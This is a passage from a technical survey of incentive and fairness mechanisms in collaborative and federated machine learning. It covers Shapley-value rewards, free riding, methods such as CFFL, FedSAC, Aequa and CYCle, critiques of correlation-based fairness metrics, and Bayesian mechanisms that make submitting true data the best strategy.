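A consortium could give every participant the same model and use money to make up the differences in reward. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a money-based scheme can replace the ρ-Shapley rule if participants know the exchange rate between model quality and money. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, analyse payments that add up to zero and leave each participant with its Shapley share of the total benefit, minus its own data costs.

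Paying participants according to the Shapley value provably never maximises the total benefit when every participant contributes some but not all of its data. The Shapley value averages over small coalitions as well as the full group, and an extra example is worth more to a small coalition because it has less data. Participants therefore earn more for extra data than the data are worth to the actual group, and at least one of them contributes too much.

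When participants' data or costs differ, Shapley payments can also leave some of them worse off than training alone. Alkarmi and colleagues therefore compare them with an older economic mechanism that reimburses each participant's costs and charges it for the benefit it receives from the collaboration. The mechanism maximises the total benefit and, under mild conditions, leaves nobody worse off than training alone, as long as nobody's data harm anyone else's model. However, it ties rewards less closely to contributions. In one example, three participants received 80%, 99.5% and 139% of their Shapley shares.

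In a simulation, three participants with 400 handwritten digits each trained a model together. When data were cheap, all of them gained under both mechanisms. When data cost ten times as much, some would have done better training alone than taking part under Shapley payments. The theory guarantees that nobody loses when participants have similar data and the same costs, as they did here, so real accuracy curves may depart from the formula behind the guarantee.

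### Contributions when data differ

Two hospitals with different patients need different data, which affects how much each is willing to contribute. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, assume that each participant wants a certain accuracy on its own kind of data and contributes as little as it can to reach it. A set of contributions is a stable equilibrium if everyone reaches its target and nobody could contribute less and still reach it. Stability in the work of Sim and colleagues instead concerns whether groups leave.

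Blum and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists if a participant's own data always improve its accuracy at some minimum rate and other participants' data never improve it faster than some maximum rate. Without these conditions, there may be no stable equilibrium. In their counterexample, three participants form a circle, and each one's data also reveal the labels that the next one needs, so a participant reaches its target if either it or the one before it contributes an example. If two or more contribute, at least one of them comes right after another contributor and can stop. If fewer than two contribute, at least one participant misses its target, so no arrangement is stable.

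Even when an equilibrium exists, it can use more data than necessary. Suppose one central participant's data overlap with everyone else's, but the others' data don't overlap with each other's. The group would need the least data in total if the central participant collected most of it. But the central participant can easily reach its own target, because any other participant's data help it, so it has no reason to collect that much. With k participants, even the best equilibrium then needs more data than the minimum by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √k. In a simpler setting where accuracy rises linearly with data, the best equilibrium needs only the minimum if each participant's own data matter more to it than everyone else's combined.

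Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, show how one free rider can multiply another participant's work. Suppose two hospitals must each learn to recognise two diseases. In the first hospital, 98% of patients have disease A and 2% have disease B, and in the second the proportions are reversed. If each hospital labels one scan, they will probably cover both diseases. If one contributes nothing, the other must label about 50 scans on average before its rarer disease turns up. Neither hospital can then do better by changing only its own contribution, so this wasteful outcome is an equilibrium.

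This example also has a low-cost equilibrium, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases even the best equilibrium can cost far more than cooperation, with no upper limit as the accuracy targets become stricter. They propose that a planner assign contributions at close to the lowest total cost and reimburse each participant for its share, which leaves participants no reason to misreport what kind of data they have. However, every participant receives money and none pays, so the scheme needs an outside funder.

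### Proportional fairness as a limit on error

Differences in data also provide the clearest case of a strong participant leaving. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, study participants that estimate the mean of their own population, as in the game by Dorner and colleagues, but without sabotage. Data cost nothing, and each participant cares only about its own error. Their definition of proportional fairness compares a smaller participant s with a larger one l:

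error of s ≤ α · (n_l / n_s) · error of l

Here n is the number of examples each participant holds. At α = 1, a participant with a fifth as much data as another may have up to five times the error, the same ratio as if both worked alone. With a lower α, the smaller participant does better than this. The definition therefore limits how badly small participants can fare but does not ensure that large ones get a better result, since identical errors also satisfy it.

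Donahue and Kleinberg prove that α is at most 1 in two cases. In the first, each participant receives an average of everyone's estimates, with the weights that are best for that participant. In the second, all participants receive the same average, weighted by data size, and none would do better alone. So in any voluntary project with one shared model, small participants gain at least as much as proportionality would give them.

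The table shows the errors for a small participant with 6 examples and a large one with 20, 30 or 40. The errors for training alone and for one shared model reproduce the paper's example, and those for personalised averages also follow from its formulas.

| Large participant's examples | Large: alone | Large: shared | Large: personalised | Small: alone | Small: shared | Small: personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
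| 20 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.440 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.306 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.234 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.96 |

With 40 examples, the large participant does slightly better alone than with the shared model. It would leave because the populations differ and the average is a slightly worse estimate of its own mean than the one it already has, not because the small participant gets too much. The small participant is also worse off with the shared model, since the average mostly reflects the other participant's population. Giving it a weaker model would help neither, whereas personalised averages make both better off than alone in every row.

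The example also shows that giving every participant the same model does not reward them equally. The average leans towards the participant with more data and fits its population better, so that participant's error is less than a third of the smaller participant's even at 20 examples.

### Evidence from real federations

Researchers often argue that institutions will not take part without rewards. In the survey chapter *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) write that participation drops significantly without incentives. They reason that participants pay for computing and communication and risk their privacy, while the benefits are uncertain and shared with everyone. This is a plausible economic argument, not a measurement of how many institutions stayed away.

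The studies above consist of theory and simulations in which the researchers decide what participants want. The simulations confirm that free riding can benefit a participant. Blum and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten characters with four participants, each of which needed 70% accuracy on its own validation data. When one participant used only a quarter of its data, it still reached its target in 94% of runs under federated averaging, but in only 45% under an alternative method that requires less of participants that have already reached their targets. None of the participants could reach 70% alone with half its data or less, so a free rider relied on the others.

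Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, tested a payment mechanism on a hardware prototype. They report up to 352% more total benefit than with existing mechanisms. A prototype can show how training behaves on real devices, but not whether an organization such as a hospital would agree to join.

The interviews by Kuo and colleagues are the closest to direct evidence, and they only partly support the argument. The federations they describe rely on contracts instead of contribution scores, so not every federation needs to match rewards to contributions. But a contract that requires roughly equal contributions also prevents free riding, and interviews with people who work on such projects reveal little about institutions that never joined one.

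## Giving participants different models, and testing whether the result is fair

The ρ-Shapley rule sets how good each participant's model should be. A federated server has no raw data to train these models on, so it has to make them differ through what it sends back, for example by withholding part of each update or sending smaller networks. Researchers who propose such methods usually report a correlation close to 1 between contributions and rewards, but a high correlation is much easier to achieve than fairness.

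### Download quotas in CFFL

Lyu and colleagues opened this line of research in 2020 with Collaborative Fair Federated Learning (CFFL). One round works as follows.

1. Each participant trains on its own data and sends its update.
2. The server adds each update to its own copy of that participant's model and measures the accuracy on a validation set.
3. It divides each accuracy by the sum of all accuracies, which gives x, and computes the score sinh(5x). The hyperbolic sine grows faster than x, so it widens the gaps between participants.
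4. It averages this score with the participant's old reputation to get the new one, and removes anyone whose reputation is too low.
5. It sends participant i the K largest entries of the combined update, where K = D · (rᵢ / highest reputation) · (nᵢ / largest dataset) and D is the number of parameters.
6. The participant adds these entries to its model, along with its own complete update.

Suppose three banks hold 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 records, and their models reach 90%, 80% and 50% on the validation set in the first round. Their scores are 3.80, 3.00 and 1.40, so the second bank has 79% of the top reputation and the third has 37%. After the server multiplies these percentages by relative data size, the quotas are 100%, 47% and 7%. Data size therefore contributes more to the inequality than measured quality does. The third bank could double its quota by claiming twice as many records as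 it has.

Lyu and colleagues tested CFFL on MNIST and the Adult income data, giving participants datasets of very different sizes. The table shows the strongest participant's accuracy under three arrangements.

| Data and participants | Correlation, CFFL | Strongest, alone | Strongest, CFFL | Strongest, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 | 1.00 | 90.3% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.99 | 90.9% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
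| MNIST, 20 | 0.99 | 90.6% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Adult, 5 | 0.98 | 81.9% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Adult, 10 | 0.92 | 82.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| Adult, 20 | 0.81 | 82.1% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

In every row, the strongest participant does worse under CFFL than under plain averaging. With five participants on Adult, the strongest gains 0.03 points by taking part, although the correlation is 0.98. CFFL holds back the weaker participants without giving the strongest one anything extra. It probably also lowers the strongest participant's accuracy, because participants with worse models send less useful updates. A large bank would prefer CFFL only if it cared a lot about keeping its competitors' models weak.

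### The cosine gradient Shapley value

CFFL needs a validation set that all participants accept. *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu et al., 2021) avoids this requirement by defining a coalition's value as the cosine similarity between its combined update and that of the whole group. A participant's Shapley value under this definition is called its cosine gradient Shapley value. In practice the server approximates it by the cosine similarity between the participant's own update and the aggregate, and keeps a running average rᵢ, much as in RFFL.

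The difference between participants arises at the download. The server keeps the K largest entries of the aggregate, with

K = D · tanh(β·rᵢ) / (highest value of tanh(β·r))

The hyperbolic tangent flattens out for large inputs, so a larger β brings the quotas closer together. Xu and colleagues call β the degree of altruism, and at β = ∞ everyone receives the same update. However, they tested only values from 1 to 2, where β has little effect. For example, if the top participant has a score of 0.2 and another has 0.1, the other's quota is 50% at β = 1, 52% at β = 2 and 79% at β = 10.

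To illustrate the rule, they gave five participants 600 MNIST images each and corrupted some of the labels.

| Wrong labels | Average similarity | Share of the update withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |
| 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| None | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| None | 0.342 | 1.1% |

The participants with more wrong labels ended up with models further from the server's and with higher training losses, as intended.

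The main tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sets of film reviews. With ten participants and β = 1, the correlation between standalone and final accuracy was between 0.94 and 1.00 on the image datasets. The method added at most 40% to the training time, while a Shapley calculation based on validation accuracy took up to 141 times as long as the training.

The accuracy results are harder to believe. With equal shares of CIFAR-10, participants averaged 61% under both the cosine gradient method and RFFL, 13 points more than under plain averaging. Withholding parts of the update should not beat sending all of it by so much. Xu and colleagues credit the way their server weights the updates, but with equal shares the weights should be nearly equal. The averaging baseline was more likely badly tuned, since it barely improved on training alone. *FedSAC* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested the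 cosine gradient method on CIFAR-10 with unequal shares and a simpler network. Its best model reached 35%, below both averaging (48%) and the best standalone model (41%).

The correlations can also be unstable. In a test with five participants and unequal shares of MNIST, the participants' average accuracy was 96% and the best was 97% at both β = 1 and β = 2, but the correlation was 1.00 in one case and −0.34 in the other. When all the final accuracies are within a point or two of each other, tiny differences between them determine the correlation.

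### What the fairness theorem proves

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Let δᵢ be the distance between participant i's model and the server's. Their theorem concerns late rounds, when the server's model is near a stationary point (a point where the loss is flat). It states that participant i has a training loss no higher than participant j's after the round if

- i's score is at least as high as j's, and
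- before the round, i's model was already closer to the server's than j's was, by at least twice the length of the update that i downloads.

The second condition assumes most of what one would want to prove. The theorem shows that a participant that is far enough ahead stays ahead for one more round, but not that contributing more puts it ahead.

The proof also requires the loss to be L-smooth and μ-strongly convex with L ≤ μ. L is an upper limit on the loss's curvature and μ a lower limit, so L cannot be smaller than μ and the two must be equal. Unlike a neural network's loss, a loss that meets this condition is a round bowl with the same curvature in every direction, so a model closer to the bottom always has a lower loss.

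The proof also has a gap. The server's model moves by the full aggregate in each round, so a participant's distance from it changes by the part of the update that the participant did not receive. The proof instead uses the part that the participant received. The argument would work if the required lead were twice the length of what the server withholds from j, but this condition is much stricter for participants with small quotas.

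### FedSAC and its submodels

Partial updates cause participants' models to drift apart, so one participant's update may not suit another's model. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so FedSAC gives participants submodels, which are parts of a single shared network.

1. The server estimates the importance of each neuron by setting its parameters to zero and measuring how much the loss on a validation set rises. It scales the importances so that they add up to 100.
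2. It gives each participant a reputation of e^(βc), where c is the participant's contribution, and scales the reputations so that the highest is 100.
3. It builds each participant's submodel by adding neurons, starting with the *least* important, until their total importance reaches the participant's reputation.
4. Participants train their submodels, and the server averages each parameter over the participants that trained it.

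Suppose a network has five neurons with importances of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5. A participant with a reputation of 30 receives the three least important neurons (5 + 10 + 15), one with a reputation of 60 receives the four least important, and the top participant receives all five. Weaker participants still train a large part of the network, but only the strongest get the most important neurons.

In tests with ten participants on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), FedSAC's correlation was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all five ways of dividing the data. The cosine gradient method ranged from 0.63 to 0.95 and CFFL from 0.30 to 0.96. FedSAC also gave the strongest participant a model 0.1 to 2.3 points more accurate than plain averaging did. So FedSAC, unlike CFFL, gave that participant the best model it could get, though by a small margin.

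However, the test was partly circular. Wang and colleagues set every method's rewards from the participants' standalone accuracies, then correlated the final accuracies with those same standalone accuracies. The high scores show that submodels produce the intended ranking of participants more reliably than partial updates do, but not that a server could work out the right ranking itself, since it wouldn't normally know anyone's standalone accuracy.

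The theory is no stronger than the cosine gradient method's. The fairness theorem again requires L ≤ μ, although here a stronger participant's submodel contains the weaker one's, so its lead follows from the construction. The convergence proof assumes that the server allocates every neuron equally often over time, but the method reserves the most important neurons for the top participants.

### Aequa and networks of adjustable width

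*Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) leaves training almost unchanged and gives participants unequal models afterwards. It uses slimmable networks, which still work when part of each layer is removed, though their accuracy falls gradually as they get narrower. In every training step, a participant updates both the full network and a narrower version of random width. The server averages the results as usual. When training ends, the server gives each participant a network whose width matches their contribution score, which can come from any measure, such as ShapFed's.

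All participants start each round from the same model, so they do not drift apart. Tastan and colleagues contrast this with IAFL, a 2024 method in which the server samples the updates that each participant receives and occasionally sends everyone the full model. Without the broadcasts, IAFL's rewards are fairer but its models are worse. More frequent broadcasts improve the models but also help free riders, and accuracy still falls short of plain averaging.

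Aequa has a version of this problem, because every participant needs the full network during training and could keep it. Tastan and colleagues assume that each participant trains inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the owner cannot read. A consortium would therefore have to equip every member with such hardware and trust it to keep the network hidden. An extension of Aequa also gives out unequal models during training.

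The range of rewards the server can give depends on how low the narrowest network's accuracy is. Tastan and colleagues require it to be no higher than the weakest participant's standalone accuracy plus the strongest participant's gain. In the earlier example of three hospitals, with standalone accuracies of 70%, 85% and 85% and a shared model at 90%, the limit is 75%. The server could then give hospital A a 75% model, so that all three gain 5 points. If the narrowest network still reached 85%, A would gain at least 15 points. A network that loses little accuracy when narrowed is good for its users but gives the server less room to vary the rewards.

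### CYCle, which has no server

In *CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), participants decide for themselves how much to share with each other. Each participant improves its own model partly by distillation, which means adjusting the model so that its predictions on the participant's own data come closer to those of another participant's model. Encryption keeps the data private.

Participant A rates participant B by the cosine similarity between two gradients, one that would make A's model fit A's own labels better and one that would make it imitate B. B's reputation is 1 if the similarity is 0.5 or more, 0 if it is −0.5 or less, and rises linearly in between. This reputation determines how strongly A learns from B and is also the probability that A shares its own predictions with B in a given round. Everyone must share at regular intervals to keep the ratings up to date.

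In one test, a participant with 80% of the data rated the other four at about 0.24 by the end, so it shared with each of them in roughly a quarter of the rounds. The other four rated it at 1. The ratings can also be harsh on a participant whose labels are mostly correct. When researchers flipped a fifth of one participant's labels, the others gave it an average reputation of 0.01, which almost completely cut it off.

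Tastan and colleagues score CYCle by each participant's accuracy gain (its final accuracy minus its standalone accuracy) rather than by correlation. They report the mean and standard deviation of these gains. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when one of five participants holds 80% of the data. The upper two methods used a larger network than the lower four.

| Method | Average accuracy | Mean gain | Spread of gains |
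|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, larger network | 90.2% | 26.4 | 14.5 |
| CYCle, larger network | 69.3% | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| CFFL | 58.7% | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| RFFL | 56.3% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Cosine gradient | 56.0% | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| CYCle | 61.8% | 6.6 | 2.8 |

CYCle was the only method that left every participant better off than training alone. Plain averaging made the largest participant's model worse, and so did CFFL, RFFL and the cosine gradient method, which were supposed to reward that participant. CYCle's gains had a small spread, but with the larger network its models were 21 points less accurate on average than under plain averaging, so the four small participants would have been much better off with the shared model. The spread of gains is also small whenever nobody gains much.

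CYCle suits only small groups, because it needs encrypted comparisons between every pair of participants. A later version also works with gossip-based training, in which participants exchange models directly with their peers.

### When a correlation of 1 means little

The Pearson coefficient measures how closely rewards follow a straight line when plotted against contributions, but not how steep the line is or how high it lies. Suppose five participants have standalone accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and their final accuracies are 90.0%, 90.1%, 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.4%. The coefficient is exactly 1, although the final models are almost equally accurate.

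A single outlier can also produce a high coefficient. If the standalone accuracies are 10%, 80%, 81% and 82% and the final ones are 50%, 92%, 91% and 90%, the coefficient is 0.998, even though the final accuracies of the three strongest participants are in reverse order. The gap between the weakest participant and the rest dominates the calculation.

*Re-examining Contribution Fairness in Federated Learning* (2026), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, proposes two measures to avoid relying on Pearson's coefficient alone. Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of participants by final accuracy matches their ranking by standalone accuracy. Each pair of participants counts as +1 if the one with the higher standalone accuracy also has the higher final accuracy and −1 if it has the lower one, and the total is divided by the number of pairs. The Gini mean difference measures how much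 the final models differ in accuracy by averaging the gap in final accuracy over all pairs of participants.

The table applies these measures and those from CYCle to the two earlier examples and two others. Tastan and colleagues devised the third example, in which the stronger participant loses almost 10 points. In the fourth, every participant loses exactly 10 points.

| Standalone (%) | Final (%) | Pearson | Kendall's τ | Gini mean difference | Mean gain | Spread of gains |
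|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 90.0, 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| 10, 80, 81, 82 | 50, 92, 91, 90 | 0.998 | 0 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| 60, 80 | 70, 70.1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 14.1 |
| 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70 | 1.00 | 1 | 13.3 | −10 | 0 |

Kendall's τ detects only the second case, and the Gini mean difference detects the first and third. Neither detects the fourth, in which everyone would have been better off alone, but the mean gain does. A group that never collaborates scores perfectly on correlation and rank order, and its models' accuracies differ exactly as much as its standalone accuracies do. The proposed measures therefore need to appear alongside each participant's gain. Even then, the Gini mean difference has no natural target, and a server could raise it by ruining the weakest participant's model.

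A different drawback of the spread of gains is that it measures something closer to equal benefit than to reward by contribution. A method that raised every participant by 5 points would have a spread of 0, even if one of them were a free rider.

Wang and colleagues address the same problem by limiting rewards. A participant's final accuracy must exceed its standalone accuracy, but the gain must be less than half of the gap between its standalone accuracy and the best final accuracy in the group. In the first case, the weakest participant could get at most 70.2%. Taken literally, no group can meet this condition, because the participant with the best final model closes its whole gap and could stay within the limit only by ending up below its standalone accuracy. The condition makes sense only if it exempts the top participant, and even then the choice of one half is arbitrary.

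Plain averaging is also an unreliable baseline because it gives all participants the same model, which leaves the coefficient undefined. Researchers therefore have to introduce differences artificially. Lyu and colleagues had participants upload and download in turn, which left them with slightly different models. Wang and colleagues let each participant train for one more pass over its data at the end. The resulting scores are close to arbitrary. For ten participants with unequal shares of MNIST, plain averaging scored −0.50 in the tests by Lyu and colleagues and 0.55 in those by Xu and colleagues. A new method's lead over such a baseline is weak evidence of fairness.

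### The Waterloo experiments

The Waterloo thesis also examines what produces the high scores. It compares CFFL and ACGSV, a version of the cosine gradient method, on four benchmark datasets with different ways of dividing the data. It then isolates the effects of the update the server uses to build the rewards, top-K sparsification, and the local updates that participants keep in their own models.

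Sparsification gave participants models of different accuracy mainly when the server withheld at least 70% of the entries. Below that level, their accuracy tended to be nearly identical. This is plausible, because engineers originally developed top-K sparsification to reduce communication without harming the model.

When a participant adds its own updates to what it downloads, its model continues to reflect its own data, so a participant with a good standalone model also tends to have a good final one. This effect, which the server's contribution measure and quotas do not control, accounted for much of the difference between models, the preserved ranking and the high fairness scores. Pure standalone training would score perfectly, so a method looks fairer the more it resembles standalone training.

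How far these findings reach depends on each method's design.

- **CFFL.** The thesis tested it directly, and participants explicitly keep their own updates. The quotas do pass the 70% level for any participant with less than 30% of the largest dataset, but that is an effect of data size.
- **The cosine gradient method.** At β = 1, the server withholds 70% only from participants whose score is below about 30% of the highest. In the example with wrong labels, just one of five crossed that line. In the published pseudocode, however, participants add only what they download, so it is less clear that retained updates explain the scores from 2021.
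- **RFFL.** The thesis did not test it, but RFFL combines top-K sparsification with retained updates, so both objections probably apply.
- **FedSAC and Aequa.** Participants return to parts of a common network in every round or receive one at the end, and the server does not sparsify updates. Only the criticism of Pearson's coefficient applies, and it applies to FedSAC's reported scores in particular.
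- **CYCle.** Each participant trains its own model throughout, so retained local learning is the basis of the method. Reporting gains instead of correlations avoids mistaking this for a reward.

### Records from different states

Most of these tests give participants different amounts of data or different classes. Participants' inputs can also differ, which is called covariate shift. For example, a hospital in one region may have older patients than a hospital in another. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which both the inputs and the amounts of data differ.

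The main dataset contains the health records of 259,480 patients, with each US state as a participant. The task is to predict who will develop pancreatic cancer. A model that always predicted "no" would be right for 62% of the patients.

| Method | Correlation | Best participant | Average participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | – | 76.3% | 70.4% |
| Plain averaging | −0.13 | 74.8% | 70.1% |
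| CFFL | 0.53 | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| Cosine gradient | 0.46 | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| FedSAC | 0.71 | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| FedAKD | 0.78 | 79.0% | 71.2% |

The correlations of CFFL, the cosine gradient method and FedSAC are well below those in their original papers. Both the average state and the best state would have done better alone than under any of the three methods. FedSAC has the highest correlation of the three and the lowest average accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with artificial shifts, the correlations fell further, in one setting to 0.24 for FedSAC, 0.13 for CFFL and −0.04 for the cosine gradient method. But these scores varied a lot between runs.

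Yu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the contribution scores. On the health records, the states' shares of the data matched their standalone accuracies better than the scores from CFFL or the cosine gradient method did.

Their own method, FedAKD, does not use contribution scores. Each participant has a personal model, which learns from the participant's own data and from the shared model's predictions. The participant then trains its copy of the shared model on only the examples that its personal model classifies correctly, and sends the result to the server. Leaving out the misclassified examples raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.78 and the average accuracy by 0.6 points. It also means that data from patients whom the personal model misdiagnoses is not used to train the shared model.

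FedAKD has the highest correlation in the table, but its server sends everyone the same shared model in every round. As in federated averaging, the server averages the results, weighted by data size. Participants' accuracies differ because each has its own personal model and its own test patients, some of whom are easier to diagnose than others. This is the effect of retained local learning that the Waterloo experiments identified. FedAKD may be a good way to help hospitals with different patients, since it was the only method here that beat training alone. But a free rider with no data of its own would still receive the full shared model.

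## Rewards that make honest data the best submission

A reward rule can be fair to participants based on the data they submit and still encourage them to submit the wrong data. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Cramér–von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that rewards based on quantity encourage participants to fabricate data or submit low-quality data. More refined scores have the same weakness if participants can work out how to raise them. Sim and colleagues (2026) present a mechanism that keeps the Shapley value's fairness and gives participants a reason to submit their true data. It applies when participants give their data to a trusted mediator, an easier case than federated learning.

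### Copying and trimming

Information gain, the measure used in the ρ-Shapley rule, rises whenever a participant adds data, and its formula counts a copy as a new observation. Suppose a model estimates a single average, and its initial uncertainty about that average equals the error of one measurement. The information gain from n records is then ½·ln(1 + n). A hospital with 100 records scores 2.31, but submitting each record three times raises its score to 2.85.

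Another score, volume, measures how varied the inputs are. It is the square root of the determinant of XᵀX, where X is a table with one row per record and one column per feature. Copying every record k times multiplies the volume by k^(f/2) for f features, so three copies of a dataset with four features score nine times as much. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that the designers of volume-based valuation also offer a theoretical guarantee against copying, so this flaw affects only the plain formula. The other flaw is harder to repair. *OpenDataVal* (2023) points out that volume ignores labels and therefore cannot judge their quality. Information gain also ignores labels in the regression models for which its formula is simple. A hospital could submit false diagnoses, which would protect its patients' privacy and spoil its rivals' models, without lowering its score.

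Testing on a validation set catches false labels, but participants who know the validation set can trim their data to match it. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, using sets of 80 to 480 images. They deleted images until a feature irrelevant to the task, such as background colour or artistic style, was as common in the training data as in the test data. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of mislabelled images. The information score in the table measures how much the training data reveal about the test data.

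| Images | Accuracy, mislabelled removed | Accuracy, trimmed to match | Information score, mislabelled removed | Information score, trimmed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +0.31 points | +0.54 points | +13.6 | −14.0 |
| Corrupted photographs | +7.29 points | +0.82 points | +1.5 | −4.7 |
| Stylised photographs | +2.74 points | +1.00 points | +21.0 | −2.8 |

Trimming raised accuracy in all three cases, and on the coloured digits it beat removing wrong labels. But it also discarded useful examples, and the information score fell each time.

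### A test that nobody can see

Sim and colleagues conclude that a data value must depend on something the participants do not know. Their mechanism uses a validation set that the mediator keeps secret, together with a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible parameter values, and updates it with Bayes' rule as data arrive. Its predictions are probabilities. The value of a coalition's data D is

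v(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T)

where T is the validation set. The value is positive if the data make the actual validation results more probable than they were under the prior, and zero if there are no data.

Suppose hospital A has seen three patients with a certain pattern on their scans, and all three had a disease. Under the model's prior, every disease rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for such patients. After s cases among n patients, the model gives the next patient a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of having the disease, which is 80% for A's data. The validation set contains one more patient with this pattern, whose diagnosis A does not know.

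| What A submits | Model's prediction | Value if the patient has the disease | Value if not | Value A expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its three patients | 80% | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.193 |
| Only one of them | 67% | 0.29 | −0.41 | 0.149 |
| Three copies of each | 91% | 0.60 | −1.70 | 0.137 |
| One wrong diagnosis | 60% | 0.18 | −0.22 | 0.101 |

Based on its own evidence, A believes that the patient has the disease with probability 80%, so it weights the two outcomes by 0.8 and 0.2. Submitting its true data gives the highest expected value. Copying makes the model overconfident, and the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In general, the expected loss from a false submission is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions from the true data and those from the submitted data. This divergence is never negative and is zero only if the predictions are identical.

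The guarantee holds only on average. If A knew that the validation patient had the disease, submitting three copies would earn it 0.60 instead of 0.47, so the validation set must stay secret.

Chen and colleagues, whose score the 2026 paper builds on, found a convenient way to compute the value. For any parameter value θ,

v(D) = log [ p(θ | D) · p(θ | T) / ( p(θ) · p(θ | D, T) ) ]

In the example, θ is the disease rate. If the validation patient has the disease, the four densities are 4θ³, 2θ, 1 and 5θ⁴. The rate cancels out, leaving log 1.6 = 0.47, as in the table.

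### What participants have to believe

The proofs rest on four assumptions.

- **An agreed model.** All participants accept the same Bayesian model, including the prior and the way each participant's data and the validation data depend on the parameters.
- **Suitable validation data.** The validation set really comes from the distribution that the model describes.
- **Honest partners.** Each participant believes that the others' submissions follow the agreed model, as they would if the others were honest.
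- **One dataset each.** No participant can pose as several.

Participants can have different kinds of data under the agreed model. For example, a hospital with less precise equipment can declare that its measurements are noisier, and the model accounts for this. In a test on synthetic data, a participant that declared a false noise level lowered the value of its own data.

Sim and colleagues define a participant's true dataset as the one that fully captures what the participant knows. This dataset can differ from the raw records, since the participant may remove outliers, or add mirror images of its scans if it knows that these have the same diagnosis.

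The last assumption matters because the Shapley value rewards false identities. Suppose two hospitals hold identical data worth 10 points, so that each receives 5. If one registers as two hospitals, each of the three identities receives 3.33 points, so the cheating hospital gets 6.67 in total. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that splitting into two identities never lowers a participant's total Shapley value when newcomers add less to larger groups. Institutions can prevent this by checking business registrations, but it is much harder to prevent with anonymous devices.

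### From single datasets to Shapley values

Collaborative fairness requires rewards that also depend on what the others contribute, so the proof has to cover coalitions. Hospital A does not know the others' data, but the argument above holds for any data they might submit. Once the model has taken those data into account, A's true data still give the best predictions A can expect. This is also true on average over all the possibilities, as long as A trusts the others' data to follow the agreed model.

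A's semivalue is a weighted sum of the differences v(C with A) − v(C), and no weight is negative. A cannot influence v(C), because coalition C does not contain its data, and honesty maximises the expected value of every v(C with A). Honesty therefore maximises A's expected semivalue, so it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to submit true data.

With the Shapley value, the rewards add up to the value of all the data together, which is highest in expectation when everyone is honest. Sim and colleagues argue that participants would therefore settle on honesty instead of coordinating on a lie, as Dorner and colleagues argued for their penalties. This is plausible, but the theorem does not rule out equilibria other than honesty.

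The paper also proves that a participant cannot expect to overtake a rival by lying, because a false submission lowers the participant's own expected semivalue by at least as much as anyone else's. However, the theory assumes that participants want only a high reward. A bank that profits when its rivals' models are bad might accept a smaller reward to spoil them. Penalties for deviating updates are meant to remove this motive.

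### Fairness weakens the guarantee

If hospital A finds out that hospital B has invented three healthy patients with the same scan pattern, A has a reason to copy its own data, because the copies outweigh the invented patients.

| What A submits | Value of A's data alone | Value of A's and B's data together | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its three patients | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Three copies of each | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

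A expects these values, given that it ignores B's data. B's data alone are worth −0.64 in both cases. Copying lowers the value of A's data alone but raises A's Shapley value, because half of the Shapley value depends on what A's data add to B's.

A reward equal to v(A's data) would avoid this problem, because honesty would be A's best choice whatever the others submit. But it would be unfair in the same way as standalone accuracy, because it ignores overlap between participants' data. Giving every coalition size some weight restores fairness, but honesty is then the best choice only if participants trust each other.

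A consortium can compromise by giving small coalitions more weight than the Shapley value does. Sim and colleagues tested this on power-plant data, with one participant falsifying some of its outputs. As the weight on small coalitions grew, the falsified data had less effect on an honest participant's reward, but the rewards also reflected less of what the others contributed. Hospitals that know each other well could reasonably use Shapley weights, while competing banks might prefer to give small coalitions more weight.

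### When the budget is limited

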